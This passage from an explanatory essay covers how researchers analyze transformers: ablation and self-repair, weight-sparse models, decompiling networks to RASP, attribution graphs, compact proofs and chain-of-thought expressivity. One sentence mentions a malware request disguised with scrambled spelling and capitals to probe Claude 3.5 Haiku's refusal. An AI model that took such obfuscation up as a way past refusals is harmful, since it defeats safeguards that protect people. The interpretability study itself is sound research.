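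MLPs are also hard to analyze because their neurons are nonlinear. ReLU(2 − 1) is 1, but ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) is 2, so an analyst can't send the parts of an input through a neuron separately and add up the results. Researchers can replace the MLPs with transcoders to get a simpler graph, but the graph may then show different routes from the ones the model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a transcoder that writes to several layers, using a small logical model whose real circuits were known. The transcoder could replace a computation that took several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. If a graph has many short routes, the transcoder may therefore have introduced them.

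### What happens when a part is removed

Researchers can also measure a component's importance by removing it and seeing what changes, which is called ablation. They can replace the component's output with zero (zero ablation), with its average over many texts (mean ablation), or with its output on a different text (resample ablation). The resulting change includes all the component's indirect effects.

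Later components in a transformer can change their outputs in response to changes in earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. The same study found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the score of the most likely token.

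A small example shows how backup can mislead an analyst. Let s be the amount that earlier components have written in favour of the correct token, and let a later neuron write ReLU(1 − s) in the same direction. Normally a head writes 1, so the neuron writes 0. If the analyst removes the head, the neuron writes 1 and the total stays the same. Removing only the neuron doesn't change the total either. Each component therefore looks unimportant when removed alone, but removing both would lose the entire contribution. Testing all pairs would catch this case, but GPT-3 has about 42 million pairs of heads, and some backups may involve more than two components.

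Compensation can occur without a dedicated backup. In the normalization example, deleting head 1 lowered the score by less than the head's contribution because the remaining vector was shorter. A late MLP that subtracts, say, 30 per cent of the leading token's score would have a similar effect. If an analyst removed a head that contributed 2 to that score, the MLP would subtract 0.6 less, and the score would fall by only 1.4.

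*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The researchers ran the model on a million tokens from its training data, applied resample ablation to each head, and compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct contribution. If the contribution drops by 2 but the score drops by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for 1.5, and that amount is the self-repair. To avoid measuring noise, they averaged each head's results over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

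Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing them still caused a small but noticeable change in the score. Ablation therefore still detects these heads but understates how important they are when the model runs normally.

Ablation can also make a component look too important. A head's output might be nearly constant, and later layers might rely on that constant. Setting the output to zero then hurts the model's performance even if the head carries no information about the text. Mean ablation avoids this error, but any replacement can create combinations of values that never occurred in training.

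### How models use their depth

Researchers can also remove whole layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applies the method to protein models, describes it as deleting one layer's update to the residual stream, running the remaining layers as usual, and comparing the later activations with those from the original run. A variant measures the effect only on later tokens, to show whether the layer computes something the model uses for future predictions.

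Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of the models contributed much less relative to the residual stream than layers in the first half, and that the change between the halves was sharp. Skipping a layer in the second half also had a much smaller effect on later computations and on the output.

They then looked at questions that take several steps, such as finding the birthplace of a book's author. A program might find the author first and then look up the birthplace. If transformers worked this way, questions with more steps should use more layers, but the researchers found no evidence of this. They also trained linear maps from the residual stream of a shallow model to that of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the shallow model corresponded to one halfway through the deeper model. They concluded that the deeper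 models spread the same kind of computation over more layers and used the extra ones for finer adjustments.

This makes the order of the layers a weak guide to the steps of a computation. A line of ordinary code can often be read as one step, but a single step in a transformer may consist of small additions from many layers. An analyst can't ignore the late layers either, because the others can compensate when one is skipped, and a small adjustment can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

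### Training with most weights set to zero

If transformers are hard to analyze because everything connects to everything else, a transformer with few connections should be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training transformers in which most weights were exactly zero.

After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron read from and wrote to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Most of the models had eight layers, and all learned to predict Python code.

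The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do it when everything else was replaced with its average value. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

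The quotation-mark circuit has nine edges. A neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the text, a head in a later layer attends to the position where the first neuron detected the mark and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit's main parts have only 41 edges in the entire network, including these nine.

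Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse, as a chart in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* shows. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. According to the review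 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The 16-fold figure also depends on measuring a circuit by counting its edges. Fifty neurons that read from 50 coordinates can have 2,500 edges in a dense model, where almost no weight is exactly zero. The same number of neurons and coordinates in a sparse model would have far fewer edges, even if they were no easier to understand individually. The models also differed from ordinary transformers in other ways, such as keeping only about a quarter of their activations at each point.

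### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by an Anthropic fellow, repeated the experiment on simple English stories, counting neurons and other nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

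The fellow then tested whether the method could find circuits that weren't there. The original task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and about 10 nodes were enough. In a nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time.

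Some circuits for a real task also behaved differently from the full model. The task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 search runs, 77 reached the required accuracy. Many of those circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right about 81 per cent of the time.

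Normalization is part of the explanation. Deleting most of a model shortens the vectors in its residual stream, so the final normalization scales up whatever is left. If hundreds of components each write a little in favour of the right token, a circuit that keeps only a few of them can still produce a high score. When the fellow fixed the normalization divisors at their values from the full model, the circuits became much larger. This suggests that even in the sparse models, many small contributions added up to the answer. In one model, however, fixing the divisors made the circuits generalize worse.

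A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested another cause. A search that can delete any set of nodes may delete important nodes together because their effects happen to cancel. The commenter proposed testing circuits with random or deliberately harmful deletions, as parameter decomposition does. The fellow's results concern the search method and don't show whether sparse training makes the underlying computation simpler. The fellow mostly used zero ablation, and thought that replacing deleted nodes with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might give more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

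*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time, which doesn't require finding a circuit. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested sparse activations instead of sparse weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, but only the eight most active neurons in each layer write anything for a given token. They asked another language model to describe each of 100 neurons and then predict from the description when the neuron would be active, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

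| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Eight active neurons per layer | 86.6% |
| Dense, equally wide | 66.7% |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 60.5% |

The comparison with an equally wide dense model separates the effect of sparsity from that of width, and most of the gain came from sparsity. In this small model, going from 64 active neurons to eight required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed together about 150 of the sparse neurons.

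These experiments support the idea that density makes networks harder to understand, but they don't show that an ordinary dense model contains the same small circuits in a tangled form. A model that can keep only a few connections may learn a different algorithm. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, reports that a dense model's computations can be described as sparsely using its ordinary neurons as using SAE features. Dense weights therefore don't always mean that a behaviour depends on many neurons, although the commenter suspected that deletions whose effects cancel out may have affected this result too.

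Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with mostly linear maps between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit for the ending of a line of code had a weaker effect. The edits show that the dense model responds to these signals, but not that it computes them with the same few connections as the sparse model.

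## What the absence of branches makes easier

A transformer is unusually easy to experiment on because it runs a fixed list of operations. An analyst can record every number in a forward pass, run the pass again with one number changed, and see what happens to the rest. People who analyze ordinary binaries can do some of this too, and branches are only part of the reason they can't do all of it.

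### Recording, replaying and changing a run

A forward pass takes less preparation to repeat exactly than a run of an ordinary program, because its only inputs are the tokens and the weights. Replay tools for ordinary programs have to record everything that reached the program from outside, such as keystrokes and network traffic. For two forward passes to match to the last digit, the hardware must also add numbers in the same order each time, and software for graphics processors doesn't always ensure this.

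Recording neuron outputs takes little storage for short texts. At two bytes per number, the outputs of all of GPT-3's neurons take up about 9.4 megabytes per token, but a million tokens would take about 9.4 terabytes.

The absence of branches helps most when the analyst changes something and compares the two runs. In the four-block program linearized earlier, changing x from 20 to 7 makes the program run block 2 instead of block 3. The two recordings then contain different instructions, and nothing in the second corresponds to the result of block 3. In a program with loops, the change could also alter the number of iterations, so the analyst would have to work out which iterations in the two runs correspond.

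When a standard transformer runs on two texts of equal length, each value in one run has a counterpart in the other, so an analyst can subtract one run's values from the other's. An analyst can also copy a value from one run into the same place in the other, which researchers call activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The analyst reruns the first text with one head's output replaced by that head's output from the second, and checks whether this makes "Rome" more likely. Testing each of GPT-3's 9,216 heads this way takes 9,216 reruns, but the analyst never has to work out which parts of the two runs correspond.

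Gradients can replace most of those reruns with an estimate. A gradient gives the change in the output for a very small change in an intermediate value. One backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, gives the gradient for every value in the network.

Ordinary programs rarely have useful gradients. If a program sets y to 1 when x is above 10 and to 0 otherwise, the slope of y with respect to x is zero everywhere except at the jump, even though x determines y. Rewriting the program without branches doesn't help, because a comparison such as `state == 3` is just as flat. Networks have useful gradients because they consist mostly of smooth or nearly smooth arithmetic, which is a separate property from having no branches.

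Gradients can still give poor estimates when the change is large. For example, if a head writes h and a backup neuron writes ReLU(1 − h), their total is h + ReLU(1 − h). When h is 1.2, the slope is 1, so the estimated drop from removing the head is 1.2. The total actually falls only from 1.2 to 1, because the backup neuron switches on.

A fixed graph also makes it easy to compare one component across many inputs. A line of ordinary code may run a million times on one file and never on another, but each neuron in a dense transformer has exactly one value per token. An analyst can sort millions of texts by that value and read the ones at the top. The value may still mean different things in different texts, just as a processor register at the 42nd step of a program may hold a file size in one run and a letter in another.

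### Would another design be easier to read?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that matrix operations may be the easiest form of capable AI to understand. It disagrees with forum members who often complained that neural networks were "giant inscrutable matrices" and concluded that developers should look for something more readable.

The first step in the argument is that general intelligence probably requires a very large number of simple, uniform units connected to each other. Animals became more intelligent by acquiring more neurons, and within a few years neural networks outperformed hand-built systems for translation and image recognition that had been developed over decades. The essay calls this evidence suggestive, not proof.

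A neural network on a digital computer is easier to analyze than some other systems of connected units. Its operations run on a common schedule, whereas biological neurons fire at separate times, which makes their interactions harder to follow. Its connection strengths are also easy to read, whereas in an analogue device, reading even one could be a major undertaking.

The third step in the argument is that the remaining difficulty comes from the subject matter. Text can describe anything that exists or could exist, so any model that predicts it well must contain a complicated picture of the world. The essay therefore predicts that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as transformers do would also be hard to interpret at first.

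Several commenters disagreed with parts of this. One pointed out that nobody knows how to program a working asynchronous network, so nobody has tried to interpret one, and that analysts might be able to ignore the timing. The same commenter thought a system with separate parts for predicting the world and for judging outcomes would be easier to study, even if each part stayed opaque.

Another commenter agreed that there was probably no readable alternative, but argued that the subject matter isn't the only thing that makes networks hard to interpret, because superposition and messy representations do too. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier support this objection. Their circuits were much smaller than those of dense models that predicted the same Python code equally well, so the difference must come from the structure of the network. But weight-sparse transformers also need far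 more computation, which supports the essay's claim that nobody has a practical substitute.

One commenter argued that interpretability research undermines the essay, because if researchers can translate a network into readable code, it makes sense to wish that developers had written such code directly. The reply was that a translation can exist even if no one can find it without training the network first. For example, every ReLU network is equivalent to some decision tree, but methods that build decision trees directly would probably never find the one that matches a large network.

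### Translating a trained transformer into a program

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Its "select" operation determines how strongly each position attends to each other position, and "aggregate" combines the values at those positions. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

Early attempts to obtain programs from transformers changed the network first. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers with discrete attention and components that wrote to separate places, so that they could convert the trained models into code. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead started from ordinary transformers trained in the standard way.

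Their method first rewrites the whole network in a dialect of RASP. The program begins with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. A first-layer head computes its attention scores by comparing a query with a key. Each can draw on either variable, so the program needs four comparisons per head. The head then produces two new variables, an average of tokens and an average of positions. The first has one entry per vocabulary item and the second has one per position, so each entry has a clear meaning, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream.

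This translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace normalization, but it is extremely long. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, with a factor of five from the heads and a factor of two from splitting each MLP by its inputs. Four layers increase the number of variables from 2 to 20,000. Since the program compares variables in pairs, it has 16,201,616 lines. The same growth in routes makes attention hard to trace. By the same rule, a network with GPT-3's layers and heads would need about 10^220 variables.

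The second stage removes whatever the model doesn't need. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each input of each operation, then train the gates to close while keeping the output the same. They prune groups of lines first, so they never have to write out the full program. They also try to replace the remaining matrices with ready-made ones, such as one for "the key equals the query". They count the translation as successful if the program's predictions match the model's on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

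For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 16-million-line program and a 56-line program from a one-layer model both reduce to three lines. The three-line program averages the tokens, which gives each character's share of the text, and uses those shares as scores. For "abbab", a gets 0.4 and b gets 0.6, so the answer is b.

Copying a list without repeated items takes two attention operations:

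```
a1 = the token just before each position
a2 = the token at the position where a1 matches the current token
output a2
```

If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, it finds the position after 23 in the list and copies the 6 from there. The same induction mechanism completes "Dursley", but here the researchers obtained it automatically, as a program that works for lists of any length up to the model's limit.

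In another case, a model had to track brackets nested up to four deep. Attention computes averages, so it gives each symbol's share of the text so far instead of its count. The start-of-text marker occurs once, so its share serves as the unit. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by one marker's share, so the depth is 1. The extracted program allows another opening bracket only while this difference is below four markers' shares.

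Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model worked on the longer inputs, and the method extracted a program for each. The method failed on the other three tasks: copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition. The addition model was right only half the time even at the lengths it trained on, so there may have been no correct algorithm to extract.

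They also used 17 formal languages, sets of strings that follow a precise rule, such as "no three zeros in a row". Models for 14 of the languages worked on longer inputs, and the method succeeded for nine of those 14. In the other five, normalization had an effect that no fixed linear operation could reproduce.

All these models had at most four layers. Huang and colleagues have not tried the method on large language models and doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data are too varied. They think such a model might contain short programs for particular tasks.

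### Explaining one prediction at a time

For a large language model, researchers can instead try to explain how it produced one token of one text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this with attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a transcoder that replaces the MLPs with sparse features. They then built a graph for each prompt in four steps:

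1. Run the model and save all attention weights and normalization divisors.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add an error term wherever the features don't reproduce the original output.
3. With the saved values held fixed, calculate how much each feature, token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output.

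Fixing the attention weights and divisors makes the third step linear. If a feature's activation is 3 and its connection to a later feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. If a second feature contributes −0.5 and an error term contributes 0.4, the total input is 1.4. These contributions add up exactly, so the analyst can trace them back towards the prompt.

The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter in the right place. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain.

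The error terms guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt it was built for, so a fairer test leaves them out. Without them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

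In a sample graph, 80 per cent of the inputs to nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or tokens. But errors accumulate along a path, so the analyst could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt. The rest began in error terms. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what made Haiku refuse.

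Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs covered only part of the computation. Pruning typically removed 90 per cent of a graph's nodes and reduced the share of behaviour the graph explained by 20 per cent.

Holding attention fixed creates a more basic gap. When Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature at the correct option, but did not show why the model attended to that option. Attention is the closest thing a standard transformer has to a branch, because it determines which positions supply information. The method takes those choices as given and explains the rest of the computation, much as an analyst might record which blocks a program ran and then explain the resulting straight-line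 code. One could explain each attention score through pairs of features, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To find out why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, the analyst needs to know what switched those features off. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

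A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers changed features in the original model to test whether the graph applied there too. One layer after a change, the two models responded in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Software makes this kind of test convenient. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making these graphs with publicly available models, and the package *circuit-tracer* lets users set any feature to a chosen value and see how the output changes.

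### Proofs shorter than a full check

A forward pass always finishes, so an analyst can prove how accurate a small model is by running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked how much shorter such a proof becomes when the analyst understands the model. They trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to find the largest of several numbers.

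Checking every input to a model that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 means checking 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. With eight numbers, there are 2.8 × 10^14. But these models attend most to the largest number and copy it, so a proof can check the least favourable combinations and show that all others are safer. One such proof needs an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For 64 numbers the cube is 262,144, which is 64 times smaller than 16.8 million, and the exponent doesn't rise as the list gets longer.

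A proof that doesn't check everything usually gives a weaker guarantee, because it has to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unchecked. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies across 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy. In a follow-up on networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) obtained a proof that was about three times as fast as a full check and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their models.

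The main obstacle is that trained weights follow the mechanism only approximately, leaving terms it doesn't account for. As with the many small routes through attention heads, these terms mostly cancel if their signs are random, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up in the harmful direction. Each extra layer adds more of these terms and passes on the earlier ones. The guaranteed performance can then fall below what guessing would achieve, unless the analyst goes back to checking cases one by one.

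### The fixed graph and the simple task

Huang and colleagues trained small models, none of which had branches, so their results help separate the effect of a fixed graph from that of a simple algorithm. For several tasks, they trained ten models with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They could decompile all ten models for sorting and seven for copying lists without repeats, but only one for counting from one number to another. Models trained on the same task ran the same sequence of operations, so the differences between them came from what each had learned.

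They also examined six models that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. They could decompile three of the six when the program had to match the model only at the lengths where it worked. They still couldn't decompile the other three, although these were small and performed their single task almost perfectly at those lengths. Small size and a simple task therefore make a readable program more likely, but training can still produce a solution that this method can't simplify.

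A simple task can also make a large model easier to analyze. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each relevant feature was active. For 36 + 59, some features represented the approximate size of the answer, while others represented the fact that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. The plots exposed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, the researchers had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could list every case. Similar mistakes about refusal features would be harder to find, since nobody can list every request that a model might refuse.

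Replay and patching work however complex the task is. An analyst can match two runs of GPT-3, or of any of the three models where decompilation failed, as exactly as two runs of a one-layer model. The analyst can then test a proposed explanation precisely, but still has to come up with the explanation first.

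## Token generation as a loop around one fixed block

A forward pass produces probabilities for a single next token. To write a whole answer, a program runs the pass repeatedly:

```
text = prompt
repeat:
    scores = forward_pass(text)
    token  = sample(scores)
    text   = text + token
until token == STOP
```

STOP is a special token that models learn to produce at the end of an answer. The test for it is the only conditional jump in the listing. The rest is one block of straight-line code that runs once per token, and a linearized program has the same form.

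The `sample` step usually picks the next token at random, using the probabilities from the pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the pass itself is deterministic, and only this choice can make the output vary. Always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding, removes the variation, as does fixing the random seed.

### What passes from one step to the next

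In the listing, only the variable `text` carries information from one step to the next. Real systems also keep a KV cache, which holds the keys and values that every attention head computed at earlier positions. At GPT-3's size, each new token adds 96 × 2 × 12,288 numbers to the cache, or about 2.4 million. The token itself, one of 50,000, takes less than 16 bits to record.

The cache saves computation but adds no information beyond the tokens and weights, which determine everything in it. A program could delete the cache after every token, recompute it from the text and get the same output, apart from rounding. The text alone is therefore enough to describe the state of the loop, but that description leaves out how the network reuses earlier work. A later position can use attention to read some of what earlier positions computed, instead of computing it again.

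The network can read what it stored at earlier positions only in a certain order. The blogger nostalgebraist explains this order in *information flow in transformers* by treating the network as a function that visits a series of memory blocks, one per layer, once each from first to last. At each layer, the function writes to its own position's cell in that layer's block, then reads the cells of all positions up to its own. In a 96-layer network, whatever layer 60 adds at one position can therefore affect layers 61 to 96 at later positions, but not layers 1 to 60. The last layer's output can reach later positions only through the chosen token, which goes back in at the first layer.

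When the network starts generating a new token, the results of all 96 layers at the previous positions are already in memory, yet the first layer can use only the simplest of them. The network is restricted this way so that it can be trained in parallel. During training the whole text is known in advance, and because no layer needs results from a higher layer, the hardware can run layer 1 at every position at once, then layer 2 at every position, and so on. *information flow in transformers* notes that both ways of running the network perform the same computation, so a model trained in parallel can generate text one token at a time.

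### Interpreter or program

On one reading, generation adds no control flow, because the same instructions run for every token and a sampled token is another value they use. An interpreter likewise fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next, whichever program it is running. Domas's ten-instruction loop, which ran both AES and Minesweeper, is an extreme example.

On the other reading, the tokens act as control flow because they select what the network computes next. If a model writes "let me check this another way" and then does so, the sentence has had the effect of a jump. Minesweeper likewise still has branches when it runs on Domas's loop, but they are in the list of addresses. Someone who wants to know why a Python program printed the wrong number reads the Python code, not the interpreter's main loop.

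Both readings describe the same run correctly. They differ in what an analyst should look for, and the second is useful only if the text or the cache contains something that works like a program counter. Suppose a model runs the summing program from the beginning, with n = 3, by writing down the variables after each pass through the loop:

```
i = 2, s = 1
i = 3, s = 3
i = 4, s = 6
t = 12
```

An analyst can stop the model after the second line, edit that line and let the model continue. If the analyst changes s from 3 to 5, the model should still add, but with different numbers, and write "i = 4, s = 8". If the analyst instead changes i from 3 to 4, the next step itself should change, with the model skipping the last addition and writing "t = 6".

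Two findings would therefore support the control-flow reading. The first is a value that persists between tokens and has a limited number of settings, each with its own next step. The second is that changing the setting makes the model carry out the new step correctly. If such edits only damage the output, or only change the numbers in an otherwise unchanged procedure, the interpreter reading is enough.

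### A transformer with a program counter

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) choose a transformer's weights by hand so that it meets both conditions. They divide the input into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of commands. Each column of the input contains its own address in binary, written with +1 and −1. The scratchpad stores the program counter, which is a copy of one of these addresses.

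An attention head fetches a command by using the program counter as its query and the addresses as keys. With 1,024 columns, an address has ten entries. The matching column gets a score of 10, and every other column gets at most 8. Multiplying the scores by a large constant before the softmax makes the head copy almost entirely from the matching column. Other layers fetch the operands, do the arithmetic and write the result back to memory. A final ReLU layer sets the program counter to the next address or to a jump target, depending on a flag.

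One type of command is enough for a general-purpose computer. SUBLEQ subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B, stores the result at B, and jumps to C if the result is zero or less. The following program counts n down to zero:

```
1: subleq one,  n,    3
2: subleq zero, zero, 1
3: (continue)
```

If n starts at 2, line 1 reduces it to 1 and doesn't jump. Line 2 subtracts zero from itself, which always gives zero, so it jumps back to line 1. Line 1 then reduces n to 0 and jumps to line 3. An analyst who watched the program counter would see 1, 2, 1, 3. If the analyst overwrote the counter with 3 after the first pass, the loop would end early, with n still at 1.

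The network needs at most 13 layers for the programs that Giannou and colleagues consider, because a longer program only needs more passes. But their loop feeds the network's output vectors back in as input, without sampling a token. They also chose the weights by hand instead of training them. Their construction shows that a fixed block can contain a readable program counter, but not whether training ever produces one.

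### What written steps add in theory

Chain of thought lets an ordinary transformer write down intermediate results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) measures the effect of this by comparing transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of control states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine does next.

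A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens. Each token records the machine's new control state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the symbol under the head, the transformer has to compute the head's current position and then find the symbol written the last time the head was there.

Attention averages over steps, so the same tape head position can give different values. If the head is at cell 3 after 10 steps, its average movement is 0.3 per step, but if it is there after 20 steps, the average is 0.15. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the network form the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) from a position x and a step count i, then scale it to length 1. The scaling cancels i, so cell 3 always gives (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 only if the cells are the same. Cells 3 and 4 give 0.997,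 so the attention has to be very sharp to tell them apart.

The gain in power depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | only problems that need memory of about log n |
| About n | at least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
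| Any fixed power of n | exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that is a fixed power of n |

The third row includes tracking five cups through any number of shuffles, which a single pass probably can't do. The constructions assume idealized attention and a slightly generalized form of normalization, and they need numerical precision to increase, though only slowly, with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

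Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can solve more problems if they write even slightly more tokens. For example, on inputs of length n, transformers that write about n^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that no transformer can solve with about n. Combining the earlier comparisons with Turing machines in the simplest way shows this only for n^9 tokens. To prove the stronger result, Le and colleagues suppose that n^1.01 tokens are no better than n. They let the transformer lengthen its own input by writing filler symbols, and show that n^1.02 tokens would then be no better than n^1.01. Repeating the argument would eventually make n^9 tokens no better than n, which contradicts the earlier result.

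Generating tokens can also add power without adding control flow. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can evaluate any circuit of T logic gates by writing about T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate, and the position in the text determines which gate comes next and which earlier tokens it reads. The order of the gates never depends on their values, so the text is itself a straight-line program. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, by contrast, each token includes a control state that helps select the next step.

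Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but the other three, which include composing permutations and evaluating circuits, probably require many steps in sequence. Without chain of thought, the models needed many layers for these three tasks or failed. With it, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. The models learned from examples with the steps written out, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the steps themselves.

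### Undecidable in theory, finite in practice

A transformer that writes intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine if its text can be arbitrarily long, so analyzing it runs into the same limits as analyzing ordinary programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) summarizes Rice's theorem, which states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, regardless of how its code is written, and a non-trivial one holds for some programs but not others. Therefore, no procedure could determine, for every idealized model and prompt, whether the model ever writes a particular word. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes similar results for idealized recurrent networks, which encode the halting problem as a question about the network.

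Such questions are decidable for real models because their context window, the number of tokens they can process at once, is limited. With greedy decoding, the text in the window determines the next token. The window can hold only finitely many different texts, so a model that drops its oldest token whenever the window is full must either stop or return to an earlier text and repeat itself forever. With random sampling, the model is a Markov chain, a system in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes language models this way. An analyst could in principle calculate the probability that such a chain ever reaches a given state.

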